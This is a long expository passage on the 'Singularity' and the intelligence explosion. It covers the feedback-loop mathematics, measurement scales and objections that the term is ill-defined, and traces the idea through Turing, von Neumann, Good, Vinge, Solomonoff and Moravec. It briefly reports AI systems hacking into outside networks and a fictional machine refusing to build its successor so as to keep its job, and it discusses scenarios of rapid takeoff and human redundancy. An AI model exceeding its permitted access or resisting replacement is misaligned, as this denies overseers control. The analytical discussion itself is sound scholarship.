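# The Singularity as a runaway feedback loop: its definitions, the concept of intelligence, and the objection that the term is ill-defined

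## The feedback claim and the ideas needed to judge it

"The Singularity" is a name for several claimed turning points in the history of technology. Most current versions concern artificial intelligence, and the usual explanation is a feedback loop in which people build AI systems, some of those systems become good enough to help build better ones, and the better ones help more. If the loop is strong enough, machine intelligence ends up far above human intelligence, perhaps quickly. The statistician I. J. Good published the argument in 1965 and called the result an "intelligence explosion". That term is narrower than "Singularity" because it covers only a rapid rise in machine intelligence that machines cause by designing more intelligent machines.

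By 2026 the idea had reached policy papers and podcasts. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, urges governments to prepare for a period in which years of AI progress take months or less. That July, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Critics answered that nobody making such announcements had defined the word. If they are right, the problem is larger than one remark, because a term without a settled meaning cannot support an argument or a predicted date. Judging the objection requires a few basic ideas about feedback, growth and measurement.

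### How a loop fades, holds or runs away

In its simplest form, the claim is that each improvement to an AI system makes it better at improving AI, so later improvements come faster or are larger. Chan and colleagues describe two steps. AI systems enlarge the effective workforce in AI R&D (the research and engineering that produces better AI systems), and the enlarged workforce produces better systems, which enlarge it again. They grant that older technologies have had similar loops, since better computer chips run better chip-design tools. They think AI may differ in how much of the work the loop includes. As AI systems take over research tasks from people, each advance speeds up a larger part of the process that leads to the next.

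Engineers call this positive feedback, meaning that the output of a process returns as input and strengthens it. A familiar example is the howl of a microphone too near its loudspeaker. The microphone picks up a sound, the amplifier strengthens it, the loudspeaker plays it, and the microphone picks it up again. Whether the sound grows depends on how much of it returns on each trip. If half returns, a sound of strength 1 comes back as 0.5, then 0.25, and dies away. If all of it returns, the sound holds steady. If each trip returns 10 per cent more than went in, the sound is over a hundred times stronger after fifty trips. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the same example and notes that with 30 metres between loudspeaker and microphone, a trip lasts about a tenth of a second, so fifty trips take about five seconds. In a real hall, the howl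 then levels off because the amplifier reaches its maximum output.

A feedback loop in which AI helps to build AI could run for decades without an explosion. The outcome depends on the return on each round, and there are good reasons to expect that return to shrink in research, because the easy ideas run out and extra researchers duplicate one another's work. Chan and colleagues add that experiments need computing power, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a single training run can take three months or more.

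### One equation, three kinds of growth

Ord's starting point is an equation that economists also use for the growth of ideas:

dA/dt = kAʳ

Here A is a capability measure, meaning any rule that assigns numbers to AI systems according to what they can do. The left side is the speed at which A rises, and k sets the overall pace. The exponent r determines how strongly the speed of progress responds to the level already reached. A 1 per cent rise in A raises the speed by about r per cent (economists call r an elasticity). Doubling A multiplies the speed by about 1.4 if r is 0.5, by 2 if r is 1, and by 4 if r is 2.

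With k = 1 and a starting value of 1, the solutions are (1 + t/2)² for r = 0.5, eᵗ for r = 1, and 1/(1 − t) for r = 2. All three start growing at the same rate.

| Time t | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| approaching 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | no limit |

Doubling times explain the difference. With r = 0.5, the first doubling takes 0.83 units of time, the second 1.17 and the third 1.66, each longer than the last. With r = 1, every doubling takes 0.69, which is ordinary exponential growth. With r = 2, the doublings take 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. These times add up to 1, so infinitely many doublings occur before t = 1, and the curve goes to infinity there.

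The comparison with the microphone can mislead, because "running away" means something stronger in arguments about AI. A loudspeaker that returns 10 per cent more on every trip corresponds to r = 1, since its percentage growth rate is constant. In AI, rapid and fairly steady progress is already normal, so "running away" means that the percentage growth rate itself keeps rising. "Fading" means that the rate falls, which is compatible with a great deal of progress. The r = 0.5 curve reaches 36 at t = 10 and keeps rising, although its growth rate has dropped from 100 per cent per unit of time to about 17 per cent.

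Chan and colleagues also use the letter r, but for the ratio λ/β, where λ describes how much extra progress comes from extra research labour and β describes how fast new ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, the exponent in the equation above is 1 + λ − β. It exceeds 1 exactly when λ/β does, so the threshold is the same in both notations even though the numbers differ.

The date of the infinity depends heavily on how far r is above that threshold. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the date under this kind of feedback, which reduces to 1/(r − 1) when k and the starting value are both 1. An exponent of 2 gives a date of 1, an exponent of 1.1 gives 10, and 1.01 gives 100. At exactly 1 there is no date. Ord warns that real measurements of AI progress are rough and noisy, so it will be extremely hard to tell which future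 an estimate of r near 1 implies.

### What the infinity means

Mathematicians call the point t = 1 on the steepest curve a singularity only because the curve has a vertical asymptote there, a line it gets ever closer to but never crosses. Such growth is called "singular growth", and the r = 2 curve, a hyperbola, is the standard example.

Hardly anyone expects the infinity to happen, and Ord is not sure that anyone working on these models does. Chan and colleagues explain that it cannot happen because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware can only run so fast. Modellers take the infinity as a sign that the model will fail at some earlier time, when a process it leaves out takes over. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg complains that the word "singularity" has led people to dismiss the subject as unphysical. His complaint seems fair,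 since exponential growth would also fill the universe if it went on forever, yet biologists still use it to describe the early growth of a population.

But the same reading also weakens the believers' case. If the model must fail before t = 1, then t = 1 only marks the time by which the equation has stopped being true, and doesn't forecast any event. The equation also doesn't tell us the level of capability at which it fails. On the r = 2 curve, failure at a capability of 10 comes at t = 0.9 and failure at a capability of a million comes at t = 0.999999, so very different outcomes can have dates that are close together.

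Growth is "super-exponential" if it eventually overtakes every exponential curve. Ord shows that such growth can occur without being singular, that is, without reaching infinity at a finite date. His example replaces Aʳ with A multiplied by its logarithm. Starting from about 2.7, A then passes 15 by t = 1, 1,600 by t = 2 and 500 million by t = 3, but it remains finite at every date.

Ord's more important point is that a true singularity requires improvements to come faster, so it is not enough to claim that they come faster or grow larger. Real research proceeds in rounds. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many fit in before any given date, and finitely many finite gains never add up to infinity, however large they are. The rounds would have to shrink towards zero length, quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. Since it is hard to see how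 anyone could design, train and test a new system in next to no time, Ord concludes that an explosion would more likely be super-exponential growth without a singularity, though this might still be very fast.

### Why the numbers need a scale

All of this treats A as a number that one can double, but doubling doesn't make sense for every kind of number. The finishing positions in a race form an ordinal scale, which only ranks things. They show who beat whom, but not whether the runner in second place lost by a hundredth of a second or by a minute. Finishing times also show the gaps. They form a cardinal scale, on which the size of the differences or ratios has meaning too.

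The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* sets out the psychologist S. S. Stevens's standard classification of measurement scales. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness, from 1 to 10, is ordinal, so any other numbers that keep the minerals in the same order would work as well. Celsius temperatures have meaningful differences but an arbitrary zero, so 60 degrees is not twice as hot as 30. The Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, so its ratios are meaningful too, and the only change that preserves them is multiplying every value by a constant.

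The growth equation needs a scale with a true zero, like Kelvin. Multiplying A by a constant changes k but not r, while adding a constant to A breaks the power law. An ordinal measure gives only the order of the systems, so it does not determine the shape of the curve. Suppose A grows exponentially, as eᵗ. If we replace A with its logarithm, the same history becomes a straight line. If we replace A with 1/(1 − log A), the same history goes to infinity at t = 1, when the original measure has reached only 2.72. Both replacements keep every system in the same order up to t = 1, so even a reliable ranking of AI systems cannot show whether progress is speeding up.

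Ord finds this problem in existing practice. Researchers often rate chess programs with Elo scores, which are essentially the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. On that basic measure, the ratio between two players' scores gives the odds that one beats the other. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, which is exponential improvement on the basic measure. Both descriptions are correct, and neither is obviously the natural one.

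Part of the theory does not depend on the choice of scale. If a measure goes to infinity by some date, so does its logarithm. Switching between the two can therefore turn exponential growth into a straight line, but it cannot create or remove a singularity. This no longer holds when one measure turns a finite range of another into an infinite one. Ord's example is the average time a system runs before it makes a mistake. That time becomes infinite when the system gets every answer right, which may be impressive on a narrow set of tasks but is nothing like infinite intelligence.

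### Three questions inside one objection

After Altman and Elon Musk had both announced the Singularity, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that, as far as he knew, none of the executives making such claims had defined what they meant. He then tried several definitions and argued that the world had met none of them. The two complaints are compatible, since a vague claim can be false on every reading. But "ill-defined" can mean several things, and a reply to one of them may leave the others unanswered. It helps to ask which event the speaker means, which quantity is supposed to grow, and which observation would show that the event has happened.

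Confusion over which event the term refers to is the easiest problem to document. Harsh Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, compared that year's statements by four AI leaders and found that they used the same words for different positions. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed humanity in the "foothills" of the singularity, while Musk declared that it had arrived. Sandberg had earlier counted nine meanings in the literature and noted that some critics would drop the term. Speakers can fix this problem by saying which meaning they intend.

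Choosing the quantity is harder, because careful wording will not settle it. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, deny that humans and machines are climbing a "single ladder", since AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. If they are right, the A in the equation may not represent any real quantity. Researchers who build the models also face this difficulty. Chan and colleagues want A to cover both doing the same tasks with less computing power and doing tasks that earlier systems could not do, and they call it frustrating that nobody knows how to weigh the two against each other.

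Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* gives an example of what happens without an agreed observation. Musk cited recent cases of AI systems hacking into outside networks as signs that the threshold had been crossed. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, attributed one such case to engineers failing to isolate their system properly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in The Week, doubts that anyone would notice the moment. He compares it to falling into a black hole, where a traveller crosses the point of no return while everything still seems the same.

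"Intelligence explosion" lacks an operational definition, one that says which observation would settle whether the term applies. The physicist Percy Bridgman went much further in 1927 and held that a concept is nothing more than the operations for measuring it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) describes this view as drastic, and few philosophers now accept it. Taken strictly, it would make length measured by ruler and length measured by timed light pulse two different concepts. Plenty of useful scientific terms also have no clear operational definition, so the lack of one does not make "intelligence explosion" meaningless. An argument about how the loop works can proceed without one, but a dated prediction needs one so that somebody can check it when the date comes.

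Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. Chan and colleagues say the event they mean is a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that packs years of advances into months or less. But to know that a year's worth of advances has taken a month, one needs a measure of advances, and theirs is unsettled. They suggest that governments watch the share of research contributions that AI systems produce and the pace of gains in algorithmic efficiency, but they name no level of either that would count as the onset. They concede in a note that specifying the event precisely is "tricky and remains an area for future work".

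## 1950 to 1965: Turing, von Neumann and Good describe an intelligence explosion

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) discussed Ada Lovelace's century-old objection that a machine can do only what we tell it to do. On that view, a machine responds to an idea someone puts into it and then falls quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer. Turing also compared the machine to an atomic pile, an early kind of nuclear reactor. A neutron that enters a small pile from outside causes a disturbance that dies away, but if the pile is above a "critical" size, the disturbance will very likely grow until it destroys the pile.

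Turing thought that most human minds were "subcritical", meaning that an idea given to them produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. He thought a fairly small proportion were "supercritical", and that a single idea could lead them to a whole theory. Animal minds seemed to him very definitely subcritical. He then asked whether anyone could make a supercritical machine.

The arithmetic is the same as for a microphone and loudspeaker. If each idea prompts 0.9 further ideas on average, one idea from outside leads to an average of ten in total, including itself, and then the process stops. At 0.99 the total is a hundred. The expected total stays finite as long as the average is below 1, so a subcritical mind, one below that threshold, can still produce many ideas.

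Here, ideas multiply inside one mind. Elsewhere in the article, Turing came close to describing machines that improve themselves. He expected that a machine would soon be able to help write its own programs, and to change them after observing the results of its own behaviour so that they served some purpose better. But he did not argue that each change would make the next one easier or larger. He also planned to write a program resembling a child's mind and then educate it, but a human experimenter would redesign it, trying one version after another. Turing hoped that this would be faster than evolution, since an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would cure it. He put the comparison with the pile among his "recitations tending to produce belief" and said that it was not meant as a convincing argument.

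### Automata that build more complicated automata

In five lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, the year before Turing's article, the mathematician John von Neumann proposed a critical size for machines that build other machines. The lectures appeared after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). Arthur Burks edited them heavily from a bad transcript of a recording that no longer exists, so some of the wording may be Burks's.

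Von Neumann started from two observations that seem to contradict each other. First, a machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes, and in general an automaton that builds another seems to need a full description of it, plus rules for assembling it. This suggests that a maker must be more complicated than its product. Second, living things produce offspring no less complicated than themselves, and over evolutionary time simple organisms have had much more complicated descendants.

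To see how both could be true, he imagined an automaton floating in a container with a practically unlimited supply of simple parts. The parts come in about a dozen kinds, including switches, rigid girders, muscles, and devices that join or separate parts. One component of the automaton builds whatever a coded description specifies, and another copies descriptions. If the pair receives a description of itself, it can build a second pair and give it a copy of the description, so the maker doesn't have to be more complicated than its product. The description can also include an extra device, which the offspring will also have, and an accidental change in the description can pass to later generations as a genetic mutation does.

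Von Neumann concluded that automata with fewer than some minimum number of parts, probably in the millions, can build only automata simpler than themselves. Above that minimum the process, "if properly arranged, can become explosive", with each automaton producing others more complex and more capable than itself.

This resembles an intelligence explosion, except that the automaton doesn't have to be intelligent or aim at improvement. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter on the history of self-reproducing machines, describes the growth of complexity in von Neumann's scheme as a result of evolution. Although he used the word "explosive", he argued only that a more complex product is possible, and gave no rate at which complexity would rise.

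Von Neumann also admitted, "We do not now know what complication is, or how to measure it". For the time being he counted parts, which he called the crudest possible standard. He thought a correct definition would have to wait until people had studied some critical examples closely, just as physicists had long worked on simple mechanical and thermal systems before they arrived at the right concepts of energy and entropy. This is a serious answer to the charge that the terms are ill-defined, and probably the best one from this period, because a science may have to begin with a quantity that nobody can yet define. But von Neumann also accepted that claims about complication stay vague until somebody defines it.

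### Ulam's sentence about a singularity

The word "singularity" is also linked to von Neumann through his friend Stanislaw Ulam, a fellow mathematician. In his obituary of von Neumann, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation they had about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. He wrote that humanity seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its present form.

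The sentence contains nothing about machine intelligence or computers. It is Ulam's paraphrase of an undated conversation, and he does not make clear which of the two men chose the word "singularity". Just before it, he quotes von Neumann's worry that humanity might lose its present curiosity about science. Von Neumann's 1955 *Fortune* essay, *Can We Survive Technology?*, fits the reading that he meant technological progress in general, since the crisis he describes there is that such progress has outgrown a world too small and too poorly organised for it. Vernor Vinge, who later linked the word to superhuman intelligence, wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal progress.

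In mathematics, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function of a complex variable comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, so knowing that the point is near gives almost no information about the function's value. The infinity on a hyperbolic growth curve is a different kind of singularity, called a pole. Both men knew the difference. If they meant the term strictly, they had in mind a future that nobody could predict, not one in which something goes to infinity, but they may have used it only as a figure of speech.

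### From a book review to "ultraintelligence"

I. J. Good, who had worked under Turing as a wartime codebreaker, first mentioned the subject in a line of his *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines* (Good, 1951). He suggested that a machine would probably go from being a man's intellectual inferior to his superior if it could do its own programming.

Good described the loop itself in a lecture at IBM in December 1958, which the company printed as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). Most of the lecture concerns the perceptron, an early artificial neural network. Near the end, Good says that once somebody has designed a machine that is "good enough", at a cost of, say, $100 million, people can use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" will clearly occur. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and nobody would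 need to work. Whether this led to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so he thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

Good had a separate reason for expecting the change to be sudden. He thought that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a "critical size", so there would be only a short interval between having no very good machines and having a great many exceedingly good ones. He therefore wanted more work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, which would lengthen the interval and give people time to adapt. This argument assumes that machines below the critical size are useless, and one can reject that assumption and still accept the feedback loop. The assumption now looks wrong, since people have found uses for AI systems of very modest ability.

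"Good enough" is also a slippery phrase. If it means good enough to design a better machine, then the first step is true by definition, and the reader learns nothing about whether such a machine is possible or whether its successor could repeat the trick. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, put a definition in its place. The argument takes him two sentences, which come to this:

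1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Gizmodo's *Why a Superintelligent Machine May Be the Last Thing We Ever Invent* is wrong to call the passage "a simple and elegant proof", because the argument has gaps, the largest of which is between steps 3 and 4.

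### Testing the steps

An advantage of the definition is that it needs no scale of intelligence. A machine that outperforms everyone at everything qualifies, however much weight one gives to chess, poetry or physics, so the objection that humans and machines can't be ranked on a single scale doesn't apply. But the definition compares machines only with people. If one machine is the better engineer and another is the better mathematician, both may be ultraintelligent, and the definition doesn't determine which is the "even better" machine. Steps 3 and 4 depend on such comparisons.

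Step 2 is true, but getting a better machine takes more than designing one. Good expected people to find the right parameters, and even the right design philosophy, by successive approximation, using experiments as well as theory. The machine would then have to be built and taught, much like a child. He estimated that simulating all the neurons of a brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars each. Even a machine that was brilliant at design would have to wait for the experiments, construction and teaching.

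None of this necessarily stops the loop. Good wanted the machine to handle ordinary language well so that its instructor could teach it rapidly. He mentioned a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He replied that a machine could improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. Still, superior intellect alone doesn't determine how long each round of improvement takes.

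The move to step 3 is stronger than it first looks, because people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and that machine is far better than people at designing machines. Since it is the best machine people have designed, it should be able to design a better one. This argument works only if being better at design means producing better designs. If the machine only produces equally good designs faster, in a week instead of ten years, its successor need not be better than itself.

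The comparison with people does not show that the second machine can design a better third one, because people did not design the second. For that, Good needs the unstated assumption that a better machine is a better designer and that a better designer can produce a better machine. Under that assumption, the first machine designs the second, the second designs the third, and the sequence never ends.

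But an endless sequence of machines, each designing a better one, can still produce only a small total gain. Suppose intelligence can be measured on a sensible scale, and the second machine is 10 per cent better than the first, the third is 5 per cent better than the second, and every later gain is half the one before. If the first machine scores 1, its successors score 1.10, 1.155, 1.184, 1.199 and 1.206. The scores keep rising but never exceed about 1.214, a total gain of about 21 per cent.

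The table compares this case with two others that have the same first gain. In the last column the nth gain is 10/n per cent, so the first four gains are 10, 5, 3.3 and 2.5 per cent.

| Number of successors | Every gain is 10% | Each gain is half the last | The nth gain is 10/n % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.21 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 | 1.33 |
| 50 | 117 | 1.21 | 1.56 |
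| 100 | 13,781 | 1.21 | 1.67 |

The last column has no upper limit, but it takes about 620 successors to double the starting value and about six billion to multiply it by ten. All three columns are consistent with Good's premises and with the assumption he left out. Only the column with equal gains resembles an explosion, but even there the table counts machines, not years. If each machine took a decade to design, the hundredth successor would arrive after a thousand years.

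An intelligence explosion depends on how the gains change from one round to the next, and we can't infer that from a machine's large lead over human beings. The first gain might be much more than 10 per cent, because an ultraintelligent machine is far better than people at design. But if the first gain is 100 per cent and each later one is half the last, the total still never passes about 4.8 times the starting value.

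The word "far" causes another problem. Good concludes that the explosion would leave human intelligence far behind, but the first ultraintelligent machine is by definition far ahead of people before any machine has designed another. In the 21 per cent case, people are far behind from the start and there is no explosion.

Good came closest to saying how large the gains would be in a remark about money. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good thought Bowden had overlooked the explosion. He replied that if someone could build a machine of ordinary human ability, twice the money would fairly probably buy an ultraintelligent one. This is at least the right kind of claim, since it relates spending to intelligence. But it covers only the range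 just above human level. Good gave no evidence for it and did not say what a second doubling would buy. The argument needs a premise of this kind that holds for each round of improvement, and the philosopher David Chalmers later tried to supply one in his reconstruction.

### The rest of Good's article

The famous passage takes up a few lines of a long article that is mostly about memory, language and the brain. The article opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", but Good had doubts about the outcome. He called the machine the last invention that people need ever make, but only if it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He cited an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and valued the machine at a million times as much, a "megakeynes".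 He added that this value could be positive or negative, since the human race might become redundant. He presented his conclusions as primarily his own opinions, including a forecast that such a machine would more probably than not exist before the end of the twentieth century.

Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a very large artificial neural network, working closely with an ordinary computer that handled the more formal operations. He thought electronic parts might pulse a million times faster than neurons, but the brain does so much at once that the machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel" to compete. He suggested connecting millions of units by giving them tiny radio transmitters and receivers. Two units would be connected if they were tuned to nearly the same frequency, and reinforcement would sharpen the tuning. He guessed that most of the struggle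 would be in reaching the intelligence of an ape. He declined to guess about later machines, because ultraintelligent machines would be designing them.

Good discussed meaning in the article because he thought it saved space. People usually remember what a text meant and forget how it was worded. If a hundred different sentences can express each proposition, a brain that stored sentences would need a hundred times as much room as one that stored propositions, and 10,000 times as much for the links between pairs. He concluded that a machine would need meanings for the same reason.

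Good's account of how a brain holds meanings adapts a theory by the psychologist D. O. Hebb. In Hebb's theory, a thought corresponds to a large assembly of neurons that stay active together for about half a second. Good added smaller groups, "subassemblies", that stay active for perhaps ten seconds after the assembly breaks up and make some later thoughts more likely than others. For Good, the meaning of a statement to a particular person or machine lies in these changes in which thoughts are likely to follow. He proposed a formula that compares the probability of each possible next thought after hearing that the statement is true with its probability after hearing that the statement is false. He presented these ideas as speculation that experiments might disprove.

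Good did not define intelligence in general, and he thought the builders could manage without a definition. In his 1958 lecture he pointed out that people might copy the structure of the brain without understanding it, though he granted that, on the face of it, one can hardly imitate intelligence without understanding accurately what the word means. His point is a fair reply to the objection that a vague concept makes the machine impossible, but it doesn't show how to tell whether one machine is 10 per cent better than another.

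The 1965 article also has a theory of how words apply to things, which Good took partly from the philosopher John Wisdom. We call an animal a cow if it has enough of the properties of a cow, though perhaps no single property is essential. Good turned this into a rule in which we estimate the probability that an object has each relevant property, combine the probabilities in a suitable function, and call the object a cow if the result is positive. The word "intelligent" could be usable in the same way, without a strict definition. But such a rule doesn't measure how much more intelligent one machine is than another, and step 4 of Good's argument depends on the size of the improvements.

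## 1983 to 2012: the word "Singularity" acquires several meanings

Good never called his intelligence explosion a singularity. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, applied the word to superhuman intelligence in a short piece for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. He wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach "a kind of singularity", as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reproduces the passage and quotes his later recollection of how he came to the idea. It occurred to him on a scientific panel in 1982 that things would change very soon after a human-equivalent intelligence arrived, and that what followed would be in some sense unknowable because "the creative impetus would not be from us".

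In the 1983 passage, Vinge claims that people can no longer predict the future once something smarter than them appears. He does not describe a feedback loop. His evidence came from science fiction, his own field. He thought its writers could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future, and that anyone setting a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

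### What Vinge meant by it

Vinge added the feedback loop ten years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He attributes the Singularity to the creation of entities with greater than human intelligence, which could happen in four ways: computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks might "wake up" together with their users, people might work so closely with computers that the pair counts as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. Much as Good had, Vinge argues that progress will be much faster when greater intelligence drives it, and that this progress should include creating still more intelligent entities on a still shorter time scale.

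Vinge expects the change to be fast by analogy with evolution. Natural selection has to test every design in the real world, but people can simulate the test in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that run such simulations at much higher speeds would open a gap as wide as the one between people and animals. Vinge calls the event a singularity because it is a point where "our models must be discarded".

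Vinge calls superhumanity "the essence of the Singularity" in one part of the essay, but in another he says the essence is an "intellectual runaway". Good's ultraintelligent machine could exist without an explosion if the gains from later machines shrank quickly enough. The Singularity would then have happened on Vinge's first account but not on his second.

Defining the Singularity by unpredictability is more problematic. In an interview that Elon University quotes, Vinge called his claim "very narrow" and said that things are "completely unknowable" beyond the point where machines surpass us. But his own essay predicts that extremely high-bandwidth networking, and minds that can copy and merge parts of themselves, will exist beyond that point. Even the claim that progress will speed up is a prediction about what happens after superhuman intelligence arrives, which he could not have known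 if that period were completely unknowable.

Vinge later stated the point more carefully. In a September 1998 email debate on his idea, run by the economist Robin Hanson (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), he said that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier advances. This claim is easier to defend because it allows for partial knowledge. Hal Finney, a programmer, had given an example in the same debate. A butterfly does not understand human society, but it avoids people as it avoids other large animals, and that crude model of us often works.

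In a conference talk, Vinge (2005) explained that he had chosen the name because a singularity in mathematics is a place where some regularity is lost, not necessarily where anything becomes infinite. He also left open how fast the transition would happen. In a "soft takeoff" it takes years, and people may disagree about when it began and ended. In a "hard takeoff" it takes perhaps less than 100 hours and comes without obvious warning.

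Vinge described observable signs that the Singularity would not happen. If engineers could not automate the design of ever more complex systems, hardware performance would level off and there would be no runaway. In 2005 he added further symptoms, such as large software projects failing and demand for hardware falling behind its growth. He offered only vague signs that the Singularity had begun, such as automation reaching higher-level jobs and radical ideas becoming commonplace sooner.

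### Faster machines instead of smarter ones

Vinge distinguished "strong superhumanity" from weak superhumanity, which is only a human-equivalent mind running faster. He doubted that speed alone would achieve much, since a dog's mind running very fast for a thousand years might never reach one human insight. But speed can still drive a feedback loop called a speed explosion, in which faster machines design still faster machines in ever shorter cycles, without necessarily becoming more intelligent.

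In the 1998 debate, Hanson quoted the simplest version, from an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In it, computers as able as human engineers need two years to double the speed of computers. Running at double speed, they do the next two years' work in one year, and the doubling after that takes six months. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … is 4, so speed goes to infinity after four years. Ten doublings make the machines about a thousand times faster, and the tenth is complete a day and a half before the four years are up. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant this only as an illustration of positive feedback. He thought it was implausible as a scenario because nothing justified continuing the series for ever.

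Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of machine learning, had already worked out a fuller model. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, let c stand for the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines that can do the same work. At the start c is 1, which means people only. He let x stand for the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and R for the rate of spending on artificial researchers. His two equations are:

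dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

In the first equation, the number of researchers depends on how much money is spent, and cheaper computing means more researchers per dollar. In the second, the percentage growth rate of x is proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff set A at 0.1733 so that a community of constant size 1 would halve the cost of computing every four years, about the pace he saw in 1985. A community of size 2 would halve it in two years, and a community of size 4 in one year.

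In this model c goes to infinity at a finite date for any positive R. At R = 1, a year's spending would buy the equivalent of the whole human community at the starting price, and Solomonoff put the "infinity point" at 4.62 years. He gave 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 for R = 0.01. (The exact solutions are 4.52, 11.00 and 21.38, too close to matter.) The date doesn't depend very heavily on money, since cutting the budget to a hundredth makes the wait less than five times as long.

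He took the middle case as his example. In 1985 he guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million, so ten thousand such machines, enough to match the world's computer scientists, would cost $100 billion. If the price halved every four years, it would fall to about $100 million after forty years. Spending $10 million a year from then on gives R = 0.1. Under the equations, the community doubles after 5.3 years and reaches ten times its original size after 9.8 years and a hundred times after 10.9 years, about six weeks before the infinity point.

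Like later modellers, Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that his equations would break down, and he relied only on growth by a factor of about a hundred. To show that even this would be a shock, he asked readers to imagine a century of technology, from relativity and aeroplanes to lasers and large computers, arriving in one year. He also admitted that computing had kept getting cheaper only because radically new devices had replaced old ones, as integrated circuits had replaced vacuum tubes. He had only "a faith based on performance of the past" that devices nobody had discovered yet would continue the trend.

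The second equation is where I think most readers should hesitate.

Hanson objected to the same assumption in Yudkowsky's version. He noted that the human population had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in how fast computers improved, and he did not think that doubling the number of hardware researchers next year would halve the doubling time. Damien Sullivan added that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next, so the loop was already running. It had produced steady exponential growth, and he saw no reason for its next stage to be explosive. Neither man had good data, but both were asking for evidence of how much faster progress gets with more researchers, which Solomonoff's model assumes.

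### Moravec's equations

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted to know how little one has to assume to get an infinity. He used two quantities, world knowledge W and computer speed V. He assumed that each fixed addition to knowledge multiplies speed by a constant factor, so that V = eᵂ, and considered three cases.

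- People alone add knowledge at a steady rate, so dW/dt = 1. Speed grows as eᵗ, which is an ordinary Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power.
- Computers alone add knowledge, at a rate equal to their speed, so dW/dt = V. Then V = −1/t, which goes to infinity at t = 0.
- People and computers both contribute, so dW/dt = 1 + V. Then V = 1/(e⁻ᵗ − 1), which also goes to infinity at t = 0.

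Moravec thought the third case was the most realistic. Five units of time before the singularity, V is about 0.007 and people do nearly all the work. Computers contribute as much as people when V reaches 1, which happens 0.69 units before the singularity, exactly one doubling time of the old Moore's law. If computer speed had been doubling every two years, V would go from 1 to infinity in two years.

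Moravec was suspicious that such a simple model produced so much speed. He had been thinking of independent inventions whose benefits multiply. For example, a better algorithm halves the computation a task needs, a better chip layout doubles the computation per transistor, and a better circuit doubles the number of transistors in the same space. But he knew that much new knowledge makes older knowledge obsolete, and that searching a larger store of knowledge takes more computing, so he tried weaker links between knowledge and speed. Speed still became infinite when he replaced W in the exponent with its square root or its fourth root. It also became infinite when it grew as the square of knowledge, which he had not expected. The infinity disappeared only when speed was proportional to knowledge.

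He returned to the question in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) and found the familiar threshold at an exponent of 1. He then tried equations that lie between the exponential and the power laws. Both of these start at x = 1:

dx/dt = x(1 + log x)

dx/dt = x(1 + (log x)²)

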